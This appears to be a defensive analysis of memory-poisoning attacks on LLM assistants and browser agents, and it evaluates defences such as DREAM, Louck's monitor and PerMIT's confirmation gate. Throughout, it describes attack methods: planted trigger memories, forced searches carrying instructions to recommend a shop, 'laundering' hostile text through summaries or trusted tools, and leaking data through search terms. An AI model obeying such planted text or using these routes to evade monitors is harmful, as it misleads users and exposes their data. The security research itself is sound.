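None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few points. The gains of 4.7 points are weak evidence of a benefit, because blocking one message changes which memories the system extracts afterwards. Accuracy in one conversation changed by nine points under the provenance check, even though the check removed nothing.

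The reranker did more harm than its accuracy suggests. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9 percent of questions. In a review of 50 removed memories, only 2 contained anything that justified removal. Another 26 were relevant to the user's question, though only 3 of those removals turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The reranker judged each short memory without access to the question or the conversation the memory came from. A search log entry would provide even less context, often just a few words and a time.

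The conversations in Bhowmik's test contained no information about origin, so the software treated every message as the user's and the provenance check could never remove anything. The results therefore don't show that provenance checks have few drawbacks. Karunanidhi's test gives a better idea of the possible drawbacks.

These drawbacks are also easy to mismeasure. In an earlier version of his study, Bhowmik reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but he later found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different model to answer the questions in that part of the test.

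### Weakening records already in memory

A filter that checks records as they are stored can't catch those that a page planted before the filter existed. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DREAM, a system that looks for poisoned memories already in the store and gradually lowers their rank.

DREAM works on each memory's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning for retrieval. It repeats four steps:

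1. Make small random changes to the numbers.
2. Measure how closely the changed embedding resembles the original, and how much it differs from the average of the whole store.
3. Mark the memory as suspicious if its combined score is unusually low.
4. Reduce the weight of suspicious memories, and increase the weight of stable ones that have helped with past tasks.

The system multiplies similarity by this weight when it retrieves memories, so a memory whose weight approaches zero stops coming up.

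Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. They first used AgentPoison, which plants memories with an optimized trigger phrase. With GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 2.1 percent, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 71 to 85 percent. DREAM also reduced the success rate of MINJA, which plants misleading examples through ordinary-looking queries, from 91 to 1.6 percent.

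DREAM was less reliable on general-knowledge questions, where 12 percent of MINJA attacks on GPT-5.4-mini still succeeded, compared with none when a language model checked the retrieved memories.

DREAM's settings also had erratic effects. In the hospital test, AgentPoison succeeded 2 percent of the time with a base decay rate of 0.6, about 99 percent with rates of 0.7 and 0.8, and under 1 percent with a rate of 0.9. A developer who picked a slightly wrong value would have had almost no protection, and might not have noticed without known attacks to test against.

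DREAM's formulas give little reason to expect it to find planted facts. Random changes of a fixed size affect embeddings in much the same way whatever the memories contain, apart from differences in the embeddings' magnitude. DREAM's "semantic coherence" measure only recalculates the similarity between the changed and original embeddings, so it adds no information about meaning. An optimized trigger may produce an unusual embedding, but a plain claim that the user likes a certain airline doesn't have to. Liu and colleagues didn't test such claims in a user's history.

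DREAM's rule for reducing weights would also work poorly for browsing history. It strengthens only memories with a record of usefulness and lets all others fade, and most pages in a browsing history have no such record because the assistant has never needed them. At the decay rate Liu and colleagues chose for the hospital test, a harmless memory of such a page would lose a third of its weight in each cycle and 98 percent after ten cycles.

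### Permission tied to origin

Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that many defences fail because they judge a memory by features an attacker can change. An agent may rewrite a hostile page in its own words, so that it looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied. An attacker may also plant the same claim several times to make it seem well supported. Louck calls all of these "laundering".

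In Louck's design, TMA-NM, a program outside the model, called a monitor, records each memory's origin when the agent saves it. The monitor determines the origin from the channel through which the text arrived and ignores any claims in the text about itself. Untrusted text can't authorize an action with consequences, such as a payment, a changed setting or a message containing private data. A summary of untrusted text stays untrusted, and so does the output of a tool that received untrusted input.

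An untrusted memory can still lead to a legitimate action if two independent trusted sources, such as a company's register and its bank, confirm the remembered value, or if the user approves that exact action.

Louck wrote a simplified mathematical model of this system and used a program to check every state the model could reach. With three memories, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations, the model had 3,270 reachable states, and no untrusted memory caused an action without permission in any of them. Versions that lacked the origin label, or that based decisions on a memory's content, allowed forbidden actions. Louck extends the result to larger systems with a further argument, which a computer has partly checked.

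The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the trusted sources are independent. When Louck gave the attacker control of two independent trusted sources, 67 percent of attacks succeeded.

Louck also tested the design on eight models. None of the 192 direct attacks succeeded, nor did any of the 192 attempts at each form of laundering. The agent could still carry out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Laundering succeeded 47 percent of the time against a defense that tracked how each memory was derived and 68 percent of the time against one that judged content. Louck programmed simplified versions of these two defenses, so the comparison is better evidence about the general approaches than about particular products.

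The guarantee doesn't cover the assistant's answers, only its actions. In Louck's tests, false memories often influenced what the assistant said, whichever defence was in place. If someone asks where to put their savings and then invests the money themselves, a biased answer is enough to cause the harm.

### A gate in front of untrusted memory

PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues' system, also controls what the main model can read. A separate model searches the untrusted memory but can't use tools. The main model can use tools but receives only a reference to each result, not its text. Before the text can reach the main model or a sensitive tool, a confirmation gate shows it with its source, and a person or another model accepts or rejects it.

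Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design and checked the core proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step. The first property is that a value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or someone approved it at the gate for that tool. An approval also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, even for a different purpose.

The other property compares two runs of the system in which the user types the same things but the untrusted memory differs. The two runs also use the same random choices and schedule. Then:

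same displays and decisions → same behavior by the main model

Hostile text can therefore influence the main model only by changing what the system displays or what someone decides at the gate. The proofs cover interactions of any length, but they assume the labels are correct, the stored text doesn't change, and the gate displays it accurately.

Neither property concerns truth. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to email a dentist's phone number to the user's sister, and a web page contains a planted instruction to forward the user's files. The gate displays the instruction and the user rejects it.

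If the page had instead planted a wrong phone number, the gate would display an ordinary-looking number, the user would probably accept it, and the assistant would send it. Both properties would still hold, but the sister would call the wrong person. Jiang and colleagues write that trust in their system denotes "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness."

A proof about a design also doesn't cover mistakes in the software that implements it. When Jiang and colleagues ran another defense from the Trojan Hippo benchmark, one that was supposed to guarantee protection, 2 of 20 attacks on the model GLM-5 succeeded with each of two kinds of memory. A search through the user's email had marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that blocked outgoing messages.

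### Who started the visit and who wrote the words

Both formal designs need a correct label for every record. In a browsing history, that label has to cover both who started the visit and who wrote the text it left behind, because these are often different people.

| Record | Who started it | Who wrote the words | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the user types | User | User | Typing in the address bar or on Google's page |
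| Link the user clicks | User | Page's owner | A click just before the visit |
| Marketer's link to a search | User | Marketer | A click on another site |
| Search a page forces | Page | Page's owner | A script's redirect, often without a click |
| Page an agent opens | Agent | Page's owner | The agent's log of its actions |

Chromium's transition labels and redirect flags supply some of this evidence. Browsers also track whether the user has just clicked or typed on a page, to block unwanted pop-ups. Chrome's history interface doesn't return this information or the redirect flags for past visits. Chrome's history page lists Gemini's visits separately, so Chrome must also store which visits were Gemini's.

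Google's server can't read the browser's database, so any evidence for the search log has to arrive with the request. Current browsers send some in each request's headers. "Sec-Fetch-Site" indicates whether another website started the request, and "Sec-Fetch-User" appears when the user's click or keystroke triggered the navigation. A search typed into the address bar would therefore normally have different headers from one that a knitting page forced, and Google could record the difference in the log.

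This evidence isn't conclusive. A page could wait until the visitor clicks on a knitting pattern and force the search right after, which could make it look as though the visitor had triggered the search. The "Sec-Fetch-Site" header would still show that the search came from another site, but it would show the same for a legitimate link to a Google search.

The evidence also has to survive summarizing, and Atlas's memories left it out. Under Louck's rule, a summary with one untrusted source is itself untrusted, which preserves the warning but spreads it widely. If 1 percent of visits have a doubtful origin, the chance that a summary of 40 visits includes at least one of them is:

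1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

A third of such summaries would then be untrusted, most of them because of a single visit. A system could instead record how many trusted and untrusted visits support each summary, and give more weight to a preference based on 39 clicks and one forced visit than to one based on three forced searches.

### One planted search from log to purchase

Suppose the knitting page plants its search telling assistants to recommend a certain shop, and Google's log records it as the user's own. An assistant with Louck's monitor later retrieves recent searches from the log. If the monitor treats the log as a trusted tool, it will treat the result as trusted too, because the assistant's request contained nothing hostile. The log has then hidden the origin of the attacker's text before the monitor could label it. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false, so the attack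 can work.

PerMIT would be safer in this case because it treats all tool output as untrusted. That would include the user's genuine searches, so someone would have to approve them before the main model could read them.

If the log instead records that another site started the search, both designs have something to work with:

1. **Storage:** The assistant writes a memory that the user prefers the shop, and the memory keeps the label of the search it came from.
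2. **Retrieval:** In December the user asks for gift ideas. The memory fits the question well, so it may come up despite a ranking penalty.
3. **Answer:** Louck's design allows the assistant to mention the shop but shows where the information came from. PerMIT displays the text at the gate before the main model can read it.
4. **Purchase:** If the user asks the assistant to order from the shop, Louck's design requires approval of the exact payment, unless two trusted sources confirm the shop's details. PerMIT requires approval before those details reach the payment tool, even if the user has already let the main model read them.

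The user would probably reject a search that gives orders to an assistant. For the three searches about an investment firm, a note saying that another site started them would help the user more than the text of the searches.

### Separating the agent's browsing

Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's browsing tools in a separate browser that can't use the user's cookies or read or write their history. A hostile page then couldn't make the agent fill the user's history with false visits. This protection doesn't require anyone to judge individual records.

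The agent would also lose access to sites where the user is signed in, and that access is much of what makes these browsers convenient. Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to sign in again inside the separate browser when the agent needs an account. But if that account is with Google, the agent's searches could again enter the user's activity log. Isolation also can't stop a script from forcing a search while the user is browsing, as in the 2025 attack on Gemini.

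In the longer term, Trail of Bits wants to extend the same-origin policy, the browser rule that limits one website's access to data from another. The chat would keep a list of every site and file whose content the agent had loaded. The agent could send requests only to the listed site if there was just one, and couldn't send any if there were more.

This would make data theft harder. If a planted search counted as content from Google, an agent that had read it couldn't send the user's details straight to the attacker's server. But Trail of Bits found that an agent could leak data through Google Search itself, by combining the data with rare search terms that an attacker could monitor, so it recommends allowing web searches only while the list is empty. An assistant that can't search after opening a page would be much less useful. It could also still give a false recommendation, because the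 policy controls only requests.

### Asking the user

These designs often leave the final decision to the user. Trail of Bits suggests showing users a preview of the exact text the model will read, which would expose hidden instructions. It also warns that people may accept long documents without reading them, which it calls "security theater".

PerMIT's gate displays the specific text it would release, so there is less to read each time, but the requests are frequent. In tests on harmless tasks, models acting as gatekeepers made 98 to 125 decisions per 120 checks. When the assistant's own model made the decisions, it wrongly rejected 3 to 14 percent of the harmless requests, and smaller models rejected 5 to 34 percent. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how accurately people would decide or how soon they would tire of being asked.

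The gate may protect the main model more by separating it from untrusted text than by deciding which requests to accept. Even when the gate accepted every request, attacks on the four main models succeeded in at most 10 percent of cases, compared with up to 80 percent for the same models without a defense. PerMIT also searches memory differently from the undefended systems, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

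A model used as the gatekeeper has some of the same weakness as training and filtering, because its decisions also depend on recognizing hostile text. But its task is narrower than the main assistant's, and the system records what the gatekeeper approves.

People can review a record well only if they know whether it is true. Rehberger could easily have rejected a note that he was 102 years old, but few people could say whether they looked up an investment firm's opening hours four months ago. It would be better to ask the user about a search when it arrives, while the knitting page is still open, and to name the site that started it. One question could cover all the searches from that page, so a page that flooded the log wouldn't overwhelm the user with requests.
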